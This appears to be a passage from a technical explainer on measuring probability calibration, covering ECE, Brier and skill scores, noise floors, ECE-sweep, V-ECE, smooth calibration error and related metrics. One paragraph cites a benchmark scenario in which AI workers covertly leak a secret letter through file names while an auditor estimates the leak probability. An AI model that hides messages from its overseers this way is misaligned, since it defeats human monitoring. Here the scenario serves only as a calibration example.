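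The researchers also tested the methods on three tasks with unknown true probabilities. The tasks were to predict increases in rainfall over an area of Germany from radar images, five-year survival from images of lung tumours, and collisions from dashcam videos. The ECE and the Brier score disagreed on all three.

| Task | Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Platt scaling | 0.070 | 0.195 |
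| Rainfall | Deep ensemble | 0.074 | 0.188 |
| Cancer survival | Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.235 |
| Cancer survival | CaPE (bin version) | 0.123 | 0.232 |
| Collisions | MMCE | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| Collisions | CaPE (kernel version) | 0.032 | 0.081 |

MMCE had the lowest ECE of all methods on collisions but only the fourth-best Brier score.

The rainfall result is the most reliable because its test set has 3,000 cases. The two methods' Brier scores differ by 0.007, while chance would move that difference by about 0.0016 if their forecasts typically differ by 0.1.

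The cancer test set has only 158 images. With 15 bins, each bin holds 10 or 11 images, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.12. The ECEs of all eleven methods lie between 0.095 and 0.138, so they give almost no evidence of which method is better calibrated. The difference of 0.003 in the Brier score could also be due to chance.

The collision test set has more samples, 3,213, but its 528 collision samples probably come from only about 30 accidents, because the whole dataset contains just 122 accidents, cut into 2,096 samples. CaPE had the lowest Brier score on all three tasks, but its lead is convincing only for rainfall, where it scored 0.184 against 0.188 for the deep ensemble.

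### Why 0.08 for collisions and 0.23 for cancer are not comparable

The Brier scores are around 0.08 for collisions and 0.23 for cancer survival, but this does not show that the collision forecasts are closer to the true probabilities, because the scores include different irreducible terms. Collisions make up 16.4% of the test samples, so always forecasting 0.164 would score $0.164 \times 0.836 = 0.137$. For an event that happens about half the time, always forecasting the event's frequency would score about 0.25.

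In the face experiment, comparing Brier scores across scenarios can be misleading. Focal loss in the Skewed scenario had a Brier score of 0.120 and a true squared error of 0.0128. CaPE's bin version in the Centered scenario had about twice the Brier score, 0.246, but a true squared error of only 0.0038.

A common remedy is the Brier skill score, which *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes as the Brier score normalized by that of a naive system. If the naive forecast is always the event frequency $\bar y$, the formula is

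$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}.$$

A skill of 0 means the model does no better than the naive forecast. On collisions, CaPE's kernel version has a skill of $1 - 0.0813/0.1373 = 0.41$. On cancer survival, its skill is at most 0.07, because the naive forecast's score cannot exceed 0.25.

Dividing by $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ adjusts for how common the event is, but not for how predictable it is. With unlimited data, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ is the irreducible term plus the variance of the true probabilities, so

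$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{variance of the true probabilities} - \text{true squared error}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}.$$

Perfect forecasts therefore have a skill below 1 unless every outcome is certain in advance, and their skill falls as the true probabilities become more alike. Skill scores calculated from Hoessly's simulations correct one comparison but not another.

| Forecasts | Event frequency | True squared error | Brier score | Skill |
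|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, perfect | 26% | 0 | 0.168 | 0.13 |
| Osteoporosis, 0.1 too high | 7% | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| Risks clustered around 0.5, perfect | 50% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Risks spread evenly, off by up to 0.2 | 50% | 0.013 | 0.179 | 0.28 |

The skill score corrects the misleading order of the smoking and osteoporosis forecasts. In the last two rows, the event frequencies are equal, so the skill score only rescales the Brier scores, and the faulty forecasts still score better. Hoessly therefore warns against comparing Brier scores across datasets even when the event is equally common in both.

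Low skill can also be the best possible. Even the perfect smoking forecasts have a skill of 0.13, so the small skill on cancer survival could mean that the networks are poor or that tumour images contain little information about survival.

Within one dataset, the skill score ranks models in the same order as the Brier score, because every model's Brier score is divided by the same number. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) recommends the scaled score for comparing conditions with different event frequencies, but not for comparing methods within one condition.

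### Later tests with known probabilities

The decision-tree experiment confirmed the main result on simpler data. The Brier score followed the true squared error, but the ICI did not. Two benchmarks from 2026 also have exact answers, but neither repeats the comparison across trained networks.

Berta and colleagues built their benchmark from real classifiers. They fitted a calibration curve to each classifier's scores and drew new outcomes from that curve, so the true calibration error was known. The median absolute (L1) calibration error was 0.012 for yes/no classifiers. The new outcomes depend only on the score, so the benchmark has no grouping loss. It can test how accurately a metric estimates calibration error, but not whether the metric ranks models by their distance from the true probabilities.

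*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models and other AI models on short written cases, such as a company's credit report. A program generates each case from a set of factors and reveals only some of them. The true probability is the share of positive outcomes among all the hidden states that would produce the same text, weighted by how likely each state is. The researchers score each forecast by its KL divergence from the true probability.

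In one of their worlds, a calibrated forecast can be far from the true probability. Half of the AI workers leak a secret letter by writing it into a file name. At medium difficulty, the auditor usually knows that the secret is one of four letters. If one of those letters appears in the relevant position, the probability of a leak is $26/30$, or 0.87, and otherwise it is 0. An auditor who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a true ECE of 0, but a true squared error of 0.186. The Brier score reflects this error, because its expected value is 0.25 for this auditor and 0.064 for the true probabilities.

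Dai and colleagues also tested multicalibration, which requires calibration within subgroups as well as overall. For credit risk, the groups included business sectors and phases of the economy, and the metric reported the largest gap in any combination of group and score bin, weighted by the size of that combination. A constant forecast did substantially worse on this metric than a logistic regression, although it is calibrated overall. Calibration checks can therefore detect some grouping loss if the evaluator chooses groups whose risks differ. However, the metric is noisy because the largest of several hundred gaps is rarely zero in a finite sample. Even the true probabilities had a positive multicalibration error at every sample size the researchers tried.

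## Small test sets: how sampling noise inflates ECE

Like the multicalibration error, the ordinary ECE is positive on a finite test set even when the forecasts are the true probabilities. In the notebook sample of 2,000 cases, the true probabilities had an ECE of 0.036 with the corrected formula. The size of this error depends on the number of cases, the number of bins and the model, so it can change which of two models has the lower ECE.

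### The noise floor

Suppose that a bin holds $m$ cases with the same true probability $p$, and that a forecaster gives all of them the score $p$. Over many test sets the share of events in the bin averages $p$, but in any one of them it misses $p$ by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The ECE counts the size of the miss and ignores its direction, so misses above and below $p$ don't cancel. For a bell-shaped error, the average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

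$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar y - p| \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With $p$ near 0.5 and 2,000 cases split into ten equal-count bins, each bin has 200 cases and the average gap is 0.028. With 800 cases, the average gap is 0.045. Because the ECE averages the gaps across bins, these are also the expected ECEs of a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The next table gives the expected ECE for other numbers of equal-count bins.

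| Bins | 800 cases | 2,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.028 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many cases or a quarter as many bins. The floor is lower for rare events, and at $p=0.05$ it is a little under half the values in the table.

A larger test set does not remove the inflation if the number of bins grows at the same rate. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, prove that if the number of cases per bin stays limited, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster stays above a fixed positive number, however large the test set. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 20 cases in every bin, their formula gives an average squared gap of 0.0083, or a typical gap of 0.09.

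When $p$ is near 0.5, the ECE of a perfect forecaster has a standard deviation of about $0.3/\sqrt n$ across test sets, whatever the number of bins, because the larger errors of small bins average out over more bins. So extra bins mainly push the ECE upwards. In their simulations, Roelofs and colleagues also found no clear relation between the variance and the number of bins. Introductions to the subject, such as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), describe a trade-off in which few bins increase the bias and many sparse bins increase the variance, which is correct for the frequency in a single bin but misleading for the ECE.

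With the notebook's 2,000 cases, perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an average ECE of 0.027, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The observed ECE of 0.036 is about 1.3 standard deviations above that average, which is within the normal range for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

### Why the bias is largest for perfect forecasts

Sampling noise can make a bin's measured gap larger or smaller than its true gap. These errors cancel on average when the true gap is much larger than the noise, but when the true gap is zero, noise can only widen the measured gap. The next table shows the expected ECE for ten equal-count bins that all have the same true gap and event frequencies near 0.5.

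| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE, 800 cases | Expected ECE, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| 0.03 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

The ECE therefore understates the improvement from recalibration. If recalibration removes a gap of 0.05, the ECE on 800 cases falls by only 0.017, about a third of the true improvement. On 2,000 cases it falls by about half.

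Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, observed this with real image classifiers. They recalibrated each classifier once and measured the improvement on test sets of different sizes. Improvements in ECE and most other calibration metrics tended to be smaller on smaller test sets, and some were negative.

They recommend the Brier score for this comparison because its change is an unbiased estimate of the change in squared calibration error, as long as recalibration does not merge distinct scores. Their plots show the square root of the Brier score, which was stable across test sizes but is harder to interpret. If recalibration removes a typical gap of 0.1, the Brier score might fall from 0.25 to 0.24. Its square root then falls from 0.50 to 0.49, so a large gain in calibration looks negligible.

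### Why squared metrics look closer to zero

With squared gaps, noise adds $p(1-p)/m$ on average to a bin of $m$ cases. For 80 cases and $p$ near 0.5, this is about 0.003, much smaller than an ECE of 0.045, but squaring shrinks real errors too. A true gap of 0.05 adds only 0.0025, which is less than the noise adds.

A fairer comparison is how far each metric moves when forecasts get worse, relative to its own chance variation. With 800 cases in ten bins, a true gap of 0.05 raises the mean squared gap from 0.0031 to 0.0056, an increase of 1.8 times its standard deviation for perfect forecasts. The ECE rises from 0.045 to 0.061, an increase of 1.6 times its standard deviation, so the two metrics detect the error about equally well. The same applies to the LCS, whose value of 0.002 for perfect forecasts reflects the same kind of noise in squared units.

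Squared gaps have one advantage over absolute gaps. Noise adds the same amount to a squared gap whether the true gap is large or small, so an evaluator can estimate that amount and subtract it. With absolute gaps, the amount depends on the true gap, which is unknown.

### Simulations that imitate real networks

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias with a method they call bias-by-construction:

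1. Choose a distribution of scores and a calibration curve, and calculate the true calibration error from them.
2. Draw a sample of scores, and draw each outcome with the probability that the curve gives for its score.
3. Calculate the ECE of the sample.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The average ECE minus the true error is the bias.

They fitted the distributions and curves to the predictions of ten image classifiers, where the event was that the classifier's top answer was right. The ECE used squared gaps, with a square root at the end. The simulated models only approximated the real networks: one network had an ECE of 6.7% on real data and 8.4% in simulation, and another had 23.1% and 19.7%. These differences do not distort the measured bias, because each simulated model's true error is known exactly, but the results describe networks of this kind rather than those ten in particular.

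The ECE was too high with many bins and few cases because of noise, and too low with few bins and many cases because errors cancelled inside the bins. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the sample size.

Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 assign most of their predictions a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave very few in the others. On ImageNet, where confidence scores were less concentrated, equal-count bins had a smaller advantage.

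The bias grew as the true calibration error shrank, and it was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which makes small errors hard to detect. A separate simulation with evenly spread scores measured how often a test based on the metric missed real miscalibration when its false alarm rate was set at 5%. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 points.

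### ECE-sweep

Because the best number of bins depends on the data, the team proposed a rule for choosing it, called ECE-sweep:

1. Sort the cases by score and divide them into two bins of equal size.
2. Check that the event frequency in the upper bin is at least as high as in the lower one.
3. Divide the cases into three equal bins, then four, and so on, checking each time that the frequency never falls from one bin to the next.
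4. At the first fall, stop and go back to the previous number of bins.
5. Calculate the ECE with that number.

The rule assumes that the true chance of the event never falls as the score rises. If so, a fall in the observed frequencies from one bin to the next shows that the bins are too small. Roelofs and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for models trained to maximize the likelihood of the data.

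In the notebook's ten bins, the event frequency falls from 0.585 in the fifth bin to 0.495 in the sixth, so ECE-sweep would use fewer than ten. Merging neighbouring bins into five gives frequencies of 0.33, 0.42, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.68, which rise throughout. This lowers the ECE of the true probabilities from 0.036 to about 0.015.

Across the simulated networks and sample sizes, the average size of the bias was 0.35 percentage points for ECE-sweep and 0.50 for a bias-corrected ECE. The team also used each metric to choose among three recalibration methods for the ten real networks. ECE-sweep picked the best method for seven networks. The ordinary ECE did so for three, about as many as random choice would get right.

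This second result is weaker than it looks, because the two metrics differed on only four networks and the researchers identified the best method from fitted curves that always rise, as ECE-sweep assumes. For perfectly calibrated models, the bias-corrected ECE was better. Four or fewer bins would have been best for these models, and ECE-sweep chose too many.

### The Estimated Calibration Index and its test

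*Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework* (Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza, 2023) proposed an alternative to the ECE, the Estimated Calibration Index, and tested both against a known error. This index is different from the similarly named 0-to-100 index that medical statisticians use. It divides the gap in each bin by the largest gap possible at that mean score, averages the results over the cases and subtracts the average from 1, so 1 is the best value. In the 100-day rain record, the gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.06, 0.20 and 0.19, and their weighted average is 0.14, compared with an ECE of 0.10.

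The team trained eight kinds of classifier on synthetic datasets of 1,000 to 3,000 cases and repeated each setting 1,000 times, using ECE-sweep's rule to choose the number of bins. On average, one minus the index was closer to the true error than the ECE was. One minus the index tended to overestimate the error, which the researchers consider safer than underestimating it, as the ECE tended to do.

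But the test does not show that the index estimates calibration error better. The test's "true error" was the average distance between the score and the true probability, which also rises with grouping loss. Every case also received its more likely class as the outcome, rather than a random draw, so a case with a nominal probability of 0.7 always had the event. A classifier that gave such cases a score of 1 would have an ECE of 0 and a "true error" of 0.3. One minus the index is never smaller than the ECE calculated from the same bins, so it will usually come closer to a target that the ECE underestimates.

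The noise formula also helps to interpret the index's value for each bin. An image classifier used to detect pneumonia in 624 chest X-rays had an overall index of 0.85 but only 0.205 for scores between 0.4 and 0.5, a bin of about 14 images. An index of 0.205 corresponds to a gap of about 0.44. With 14 images, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.11, so the miscalibration in that bin is probably real.

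### How the ranking reverses

A perfectly calibrated model can have a higher expected ECE than a miscalibrated one if it is tested on fewer cases. In the table of true gaps, such a model has an expected ECE of 0.045 on 800 cases, while a model that is off by 0.03 in every bin has 0.038 on 2,000 cases. Using different numbers of bins can also reverse the ranking. On 2,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.063 with 50 bins, while a model that is off by 0.05 has 0.053 with ten bins.

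If two models are tested on the same cases and have equally noisy bins, the bias alone does not reverse their order on average, because expected ECE rises with the true calibration gap. But the bias brings their ECE values closer together, so chance can more easily reverse the order.

ECE can rank a miscalibrated forecaster above a perfect one, even on the same cases, because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose that 800 cases have true probabilities spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, and a perfect forecaster reports these probabilities. A miscalibrated forecaster gives half of the cases a score of 0.52 and the other half 0.58, but the event happens in 62% of the cases with the lower score and 48% of those with the higher score. Both of its scores are off by 0.10 in opposite directions, so the errors cancel if the scores fall in the same bin.

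| Metric | Perfect forecaster | Muddled forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| True calibration error (L1) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| Expected ECE, 20 equal-width bins | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| Expected KS error | 0.019 | about 0.05 |

With ten bins, all the muddled forecaster's scores fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the errors cancel. Its ECE is also less noisy because all 800 cases are in that one bin. More data would not correct the ranking, since both ECEs would approach zero. Using twenty bins separates the two scores and ranks the forecasters correctly.

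ECE-sweep would not detect the problem. With two bins, the event frequency falls from 0.62 to 0.48, so the rule goes back to a single bin and gives an ECE of 0.014. A calibration curve that falls like this is unusual, but ECE-sweep cannot distinguish it from noise.

The KS error ranks the two forecasters correctly because its running total includes the first half's error before the second half cancels it. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend such cumulative metrics because they need no bins. For perfect forecasts, the KS error is about 1.25 times $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ when all cases have similar probabilities. With $p$ near 0.5 and 800 cases, this is 0.022, half the floor of the ten-bin ECE. The value for perfect forecasts always shrinks as the test set grows. However, the KS error still understates the miscalibration of overconfident models.

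### Subtracting the noise from the squared ECE

In 2012, weather and climate researchers published a bias correction for squared gaps. In each bin, it subtracts an estimate $v_b$ of the part that comes from noise. If $g_b$ is the gap between mean score and event frequency,

$$\text{corrected value} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big(g_b^2 - v_b\big), \qquad v_b = \frac{\bar y_b-\bar y_b^{\,2}}{n_b-1}.$$

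The subtracted term is an unbiased estimate of $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of cases in the bin. Lai and colleagues use the same estimate of $p(1-p)$ for groups of borrowers. For the notebook's true probabilities, the average squared gap over ten bins is 0.0017 and the correction is 0.0012, which leaves 0.0005.

The corrected value can be negative. If a bin of 80 cases has a mean score of 0.50 and an event frequency of 0.52, its squared gap is 0.0004, the correction is 0.0032, and the difference is −0.0028. Replacing a negative total with zero brings back some upward bias. The correction removes only sampling noise, so a muddled forecaster would still get a value near zero with ten bins.

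No similar correction can exist for absolute gaps. Berta and colleagues prove this with a model that gives every case a score of 0.5. If the event happens with probability $\theta$, the true L1 error is $|\theta-0.5|$. An estimator assigns a number to each possible count of events in the sample, and its expected value is the average of these numbers weighted by the chance of each count. With two cases, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 events are $(1-\theta)^2$, $2\theta(1-\theta)$ and $\theta^2$. The chances are polynomials in $\theta$ for any sample size, so the expected value is also a polynomial. Polynomials are smooth, but $|\theta-0.5|$ has a corner at 0.5, so no estimator's expected value can equal it for every $\theta$. The squared error $(\theta-0.5)^2$ is a polynomial, which is why it has an unbiased estimator.

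### V-ECE

V-ECE, Berta and colleagues' estimator, is biased downward instead. It splits the test cases into five parts and estimates the direction of the gaps in each part with a recalibration function fitted on the other four. The function combines temperature scaling with a small set of boosted trees.

The judgement comes from other cases, so it is not affected by the noise in the cases it applies to. The estimate therefore averages zero for perfectly calibrated forecasts. With 800 cases and probabilities near 0.5, it varies by about 0.02. Replacing negative values with zero raises its average to a little under 0.01, compared with 0.045 for the ten-bin ECE.

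In the benchmark with known calibration curves, the researchers compared 17 estimators on 176 yes/no classifiers. The test sets had about 950 to 9,600 cases, and the binned metrics used 15 bins. The table shows each estimator's total absolute error as a share of the total true error, and the median ratio of its estimate to the true value.

| Quantity | Estimator | Error relative to truth | Median ratio | Estimates above truth |
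|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ECE, equal-width | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| L1 | ECE, equal-count | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| L1 | V-ECE | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| Squared | ECE, equal-width | 77% | 2.54 | 94% |
| Squared | Bias-corrected ECE | 25% | 0.97 | 45% |
| Squared | V-ECE | 25% | 0.48 | 16% |

The ordinary ECE overestimated calibration error most of the time, as expected from the noise formula. For the squared error, V-ECE and the bias-corrected ECE are statistically tied in the paper's detailed table, although the main text describes V-ECE as significantly more accurate. V-ECE typically recovered less than half of the squared error, because recovering it requires the recalibration function to estimate the event frequency itself, not just the direction of the gap.

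V-ECE was the most accurate estimator but not the best at ranking models. For each of 22 datasets, the researchers ranked eight models by their true and estimated L1 errors. The rank correlation was 0.79 for the equal-width ECE and 0.66 for V-ECE. The ECE identified the best-calibrated model in 59% of the trials, compared with 32% for V-ECE. The researchers' explanation is that an overestimate shared by all models leaves their order unchanged. When there were more than two classes, V-ECE ranked models best, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.73 for the one existing estimator in that comparison. V-ECE takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop, while a binned ECE takes less than a millisecond.

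### What remains a matter of choice

Binned metrics still require choosing the number and type of bins. In the same benchmark, switching from 15 equal-width bins to 15 equal-count bins made the ECE more accurate but lowered its rank correlation with the truth from 0.79 to 0.71. This difference is about as large as the uncertainty of each correlation, so it does not show which type ranks models better, only that a less biased metric need not rank them better.

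The noise floor also helps explain why Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECEs with 100 and 500 bins after temperature scaling. The remaining differences between the networks were small, and going from 100 to 500 bins more than doubles the floor.

Smoothing requires choosing a window width instead of a number of bins. If the LCS averaged the nearest 5% of cases instead of 15%, its expected value for perfect forecasts would triple from 0.002 to 0.006, the same as the true squared error of the underconfident scores with $\gamma=1/3$. A very wide window would reduce the noise but blur the calibration curve.

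Some smoothed metrics set the smoothing width automatically, with mixed results. Roelofs and colleagues tested a kernel estimator that had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for models that resembled real networks. In the V-ECE benchmark, another kernel estimator had a median ratio of 2.2. A smoothed ECE, whose width equals the error it reports, was typically 43% too high but ranked the models about as well as the equal-width ECE, with a correlation of 0.78.

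An evaluator can find the noise floor for any metric and settings by simulation. They keep the model's scores, draw new outcomes as if every score were the true probability, calculate the metric, and repeat this about a thousand times. If the model's actual value lies within the range of the simulated values, the test set gives no clear evidence of miscalibration, and a ranking based on such values is mostly noise.

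## Small changes in the forecasts that make ECE jump

Even with unlimited test data, which removes sampling noise, the ECE can jump: changing the scores by 0.001 can move the true calibration error from 0 to about 0.5.

### A score of 0.5 for everyone

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common kinds of case, A and B. The event never happens in A and always happens in B. A model that gives every case a score of 0.5 has a true calibration error of 0, because the event happens in half of the cases with that score. Its true squared error is 0.25, all of it grouping loss.

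Suppose the model now gives A a score of 0.499 and B a score of 0.501. The event never happens at 0.499 and always happens at 0.501, so the gap is 0.499 at both scores and the true calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499. The true squared error falls slightly, from 0.25 to $0.499^2 \approx 0.249$. The change converts nearly all the grouping loss into squared calibration error.

The jump in ECE reflects a real change, because a recalibration function could now make the forecasts perfect by mapping 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1. No function could do that for a constant score. But anyone who reads the scores as probabilities gets practically the same forecasts as before.

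The binned ECE depends on whether a bin edge lies between the two scores. With 15 equal-width bins, both scores fall into the middle bin, which is centred on 0.5, and their errors cancel, so the ECE is 0. With 10 or 20 equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the scores, and the ECE is 0.499. With 15 equal-count bins it is 0.466, because the errors cancel only in the middle bin, which contains both scores. The KS error uses no bins but also jumps, from 0 to 0.25.

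### Where the jumps occur

Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, worked out exactly which forecasts are at risk. An arbitrarily small change can give every kind of case its own score. The calibration curve then equals the true probability, and the true calibration error becomes the average distance from score to truth. The ECE is therefore continuous at a forecaster if, and only if,

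$$\mathbb{E}|S-C| = \mathbb{E}|S-Q| .$$

In the invented town, the informed forecaster satisfies this condition because both sides are 0. For the constant forecaster, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.25, so tiny changes that depend on the wind raise the ECE from 0 to about 0.25. Grouping loss alone does not cause a jump. If a model gives 0.9 to an equal mix of cases with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, both sides are 0.5, because 0.9 is too high for every case and so no errors cancel. The researchers also prove that forecasts very close to a given one can have a much higher ECE, but not a much lower one.

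If there are finitely many kinds of case, a jump requires a model that gives exactly the same score to two of them, which a trained model rarely does. With continuous features, however, the ECE can jump even when no two cases share a score. In the paper's example, a calibrated forecaster reports a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a second feature settles the outcome. A tiny change can hide the second feature in the last digits of the score, and the ECE rises from 0 to about 1/3. (The paper prints 1/2, but its integral equals 1/3.)

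Real networks resemble this second situation. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a neural network probably gives a different score to every person, so its ECE in the strict sense is likely to overstate how far it is from calibration. Strictly speaking, a network that gives each kind of case a unique score also has no grouping loss. The split into calibration error and grouping loss is therefore useful in practice only if similar scores are treated as the same.

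### Distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster

Błasiok and colleagues propose a different quantity as the ground truth. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE} = \min_{G\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}|S-G| .$$

For the scores 0.499 and 0.501, the nearest calibrated forecaster predicts 0.5 for everyone, so the distance is 0.001. This distance cannot jump, because moving the scores by 0.001 on average changes it by at most 0.001. It is also never larger than the true L1 calibration error, since replacing each $S$ by its $C$ gives a calibrated forecaster.

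However, scores and outcomes alone do not determine this distance. Suppose half of the cases have a score of 0.4 and half have a score of 0.6, and the event happens in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Two quite different populations could produce these results.

- Everyone with a score of 0.4 has a true probability of 0.6, and everyone with a score of 0.6 has one of 0.4. The nearest calibrated forecaster says 0.5 to everyone, at a distance of 0.1.
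- Four fifths of the cases have a true probability of 0.5. Of the rest, half are certain to have the event but were scored 0.4, and half are certain not to have it but were scored 0.6. Swapping the scores of these two small groups produces a calibrated forecaster. This changes 20% of the scores by 0.2, so the distance is at most 0.04.

With scores of 0.49 and 0.51 and frequencies reversed in the same way, the distances would be 0.01 and at most 0.0004. The smaller distance shrinks with the square of the larger one, so no metric that uses only scores and outcomes can determine the distance more precisely than this quadratic relationship allows.

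### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, comes as close as this limit allows. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) calls it essentially the best approximation available. Its definition is

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(S)\,(Y-S)\big],$$

where the weight $w(S)$ must lie between −1 and 1 and may not change by more than the score does. Without this last condition, the best weight would be 1 wherever scores are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the result would be the ordinary L1 calibration error. The condition forces nearby scores to have nearly equal weights, so opposite errors at nearby scores mostly cancel.

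In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002. The smooth calibration error is therefore $\tfrac12 \times 0.499 \times 0.002 = 0.0005$, half the true distance. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) states the general guarantee as

$$\text{smCE} \le \text{dCE} \le 4\sqrt{2\,\text{smCE}} .$$

In this example, the smooth calibration error places the distance from calibration between 0.0005 and 0.126. The upper limit is 126 times the actual distance of 0.001, so the smooth calibration error has to be very small to rule out a large distance.

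For evaluators who want to keep bins, Błasiok and colleagues prove that the distance from calibration is at most the binned ECE plus the average bin width, apart from sampling error. In the example, this upper limit is 0.067 with 15 bins, but with 10 bins it is 0.6, which is too high to be useful. Błasiok and colleagues also recommend shifting all the bin edges together by a random amount. With bins 0.1 wide, an edge would then fall between 0.499 and 0.501 only 2% of the time, so the binned ECE would average about 0.01.

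*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, smooths ECE with a fixed width of 0.05 so that the results are easier to compare with binned values in earlier work. At that width, the smoothed ECE is at most 21 times the smallest distance from calibration that fits the scores and outcomes. For the scores 0.499 and 0.501, the smoothed ECE is therefore at most 0.021.

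### What a small distance does not guarantee

If A instead gets 0.501 and B gets 0.499, the distance from calibration is still 0.001 and the smooth calibration error is still 0.0005. But someone who acts whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would be wrong every time. They could have seen the problem from the true calibration error, which is 0.501.

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues call a metric testable if a finite sample can establish that its value is small, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. The distance from calibration is testable but not actionable, while the ECE is actionable but testable only for forecasters whose scores form a step function, which excludes ordinary logistic regression.

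Their alternative, the cutoff calibration error, measures how much each interval of scores contributes to the overall average of outcome minus score, and takes the largest contribution in absolute value. It is testable, and it protects decision-makers against rules that a simple monotone adjustment of the scores would improve. But it still jumps when the forecasts change slightly. In the example it is 0.25 with the scores in either order.

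*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that the smooth calibration error can guide decisions only through its square root, which is harder to estimate. Halving the estimation error for the square root takes 16 times as many cases, compared with 8 times for the binned ECE and 4 times for the smooth calibration error itself. The paper proposes a measure called SCDL that changes only slightly when the scores change slightly and still protects a decision-maker who acts on rounded scores. If both scores in the reversed example were rounded to 0.5, the decisions would be right half the time instead of never.

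### Logit smoothing and pretrained image classifiers

Chidambaram and colleagues defend the ECE on practical grounds. They suspected that noise in data and training keeps real models away from the jumps, and they built a continuous version of the ECE to check. The logit-smoothed ECE (LS-ECE) works in three steps:

1. Convert each score to log-odds.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and convert the result back to a score $T$.
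3. Compute the L1 calibration error of the noisy score, $\mathbb{E}\big|\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T]-T\big|$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise blurs the scores 0.499 and 0.501 together. The LS-ECE is then about 0.020 for the constant score, 0.004 for the scores 0.499 and 0.501, and 0.036 if those two scores are swapped. The constant score does not get zero because the noise miscalibrates it. The result in this extreme case also depends on $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the noise is too small to mix the two scores, and the LS-ECE of 0.499 and 0.501 is about 0.5 again.

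The researchers first simulated 1,000 cases with scores of about 0.4999 and 0.5001 and varied the number of bins from 1 to 100. The binned ECE alternated between about 0 and about 0.5. The LS-ECE, with $\sigma$ set to one divided by the number of bins, stayed close to zero except when $\sigma$ was near 1.

They then tested pretrained image classifiers, using the probability of the top answer. The networks were ResNet-32, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18, ResNet-50, EfficientNet, MobileNetV3, a Vision Transformer and RegNet on ImageNet. They used 1, 10, 20, ..., 100 bins and estimated each LS-ECE from 10,000 noisy scores. The binned ECE barely changed with the number of bins, and the LS-ECE followed it closely. On the CIFAR datasets, both metrics picked the same network as best calibrated at every setting. On ImageNet, the binned ECE, the LS-ECE and a kernel-smoothed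 ECE were nearly identical. The paper shows these differences only in plots.

This is good evidence that the position of the bin edges hardly matters for such networks. It is weaker evidence that the binned ECE equals the true calibration error, because both metrics pool neighbouring scores and would not detect information in the fourth decimal of the scores. Chidambaram and colleagues call the experiments initial and do not claim that the LS-ECE is a better metric. The test also did not include recalibrated networks, for which Tao and colleagues found that the number of bins matters much more.

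Lane adds a practical objection: the LS-ECE relies on random draws, which may be undesirable when a metric has to certify a system.

### Multiplying the errors of neighbours

In September 2026 Chatterjee and Barber proposed a metric without bins, noise or a smoothing width, in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. Their rankECE sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error by that of the next case, and averages the products:

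$$\text{rankECE} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(Y_{(i)}-S_{(i)}\big)\big(Y_{(i+1)}-S_{(i+1)}\big).$$

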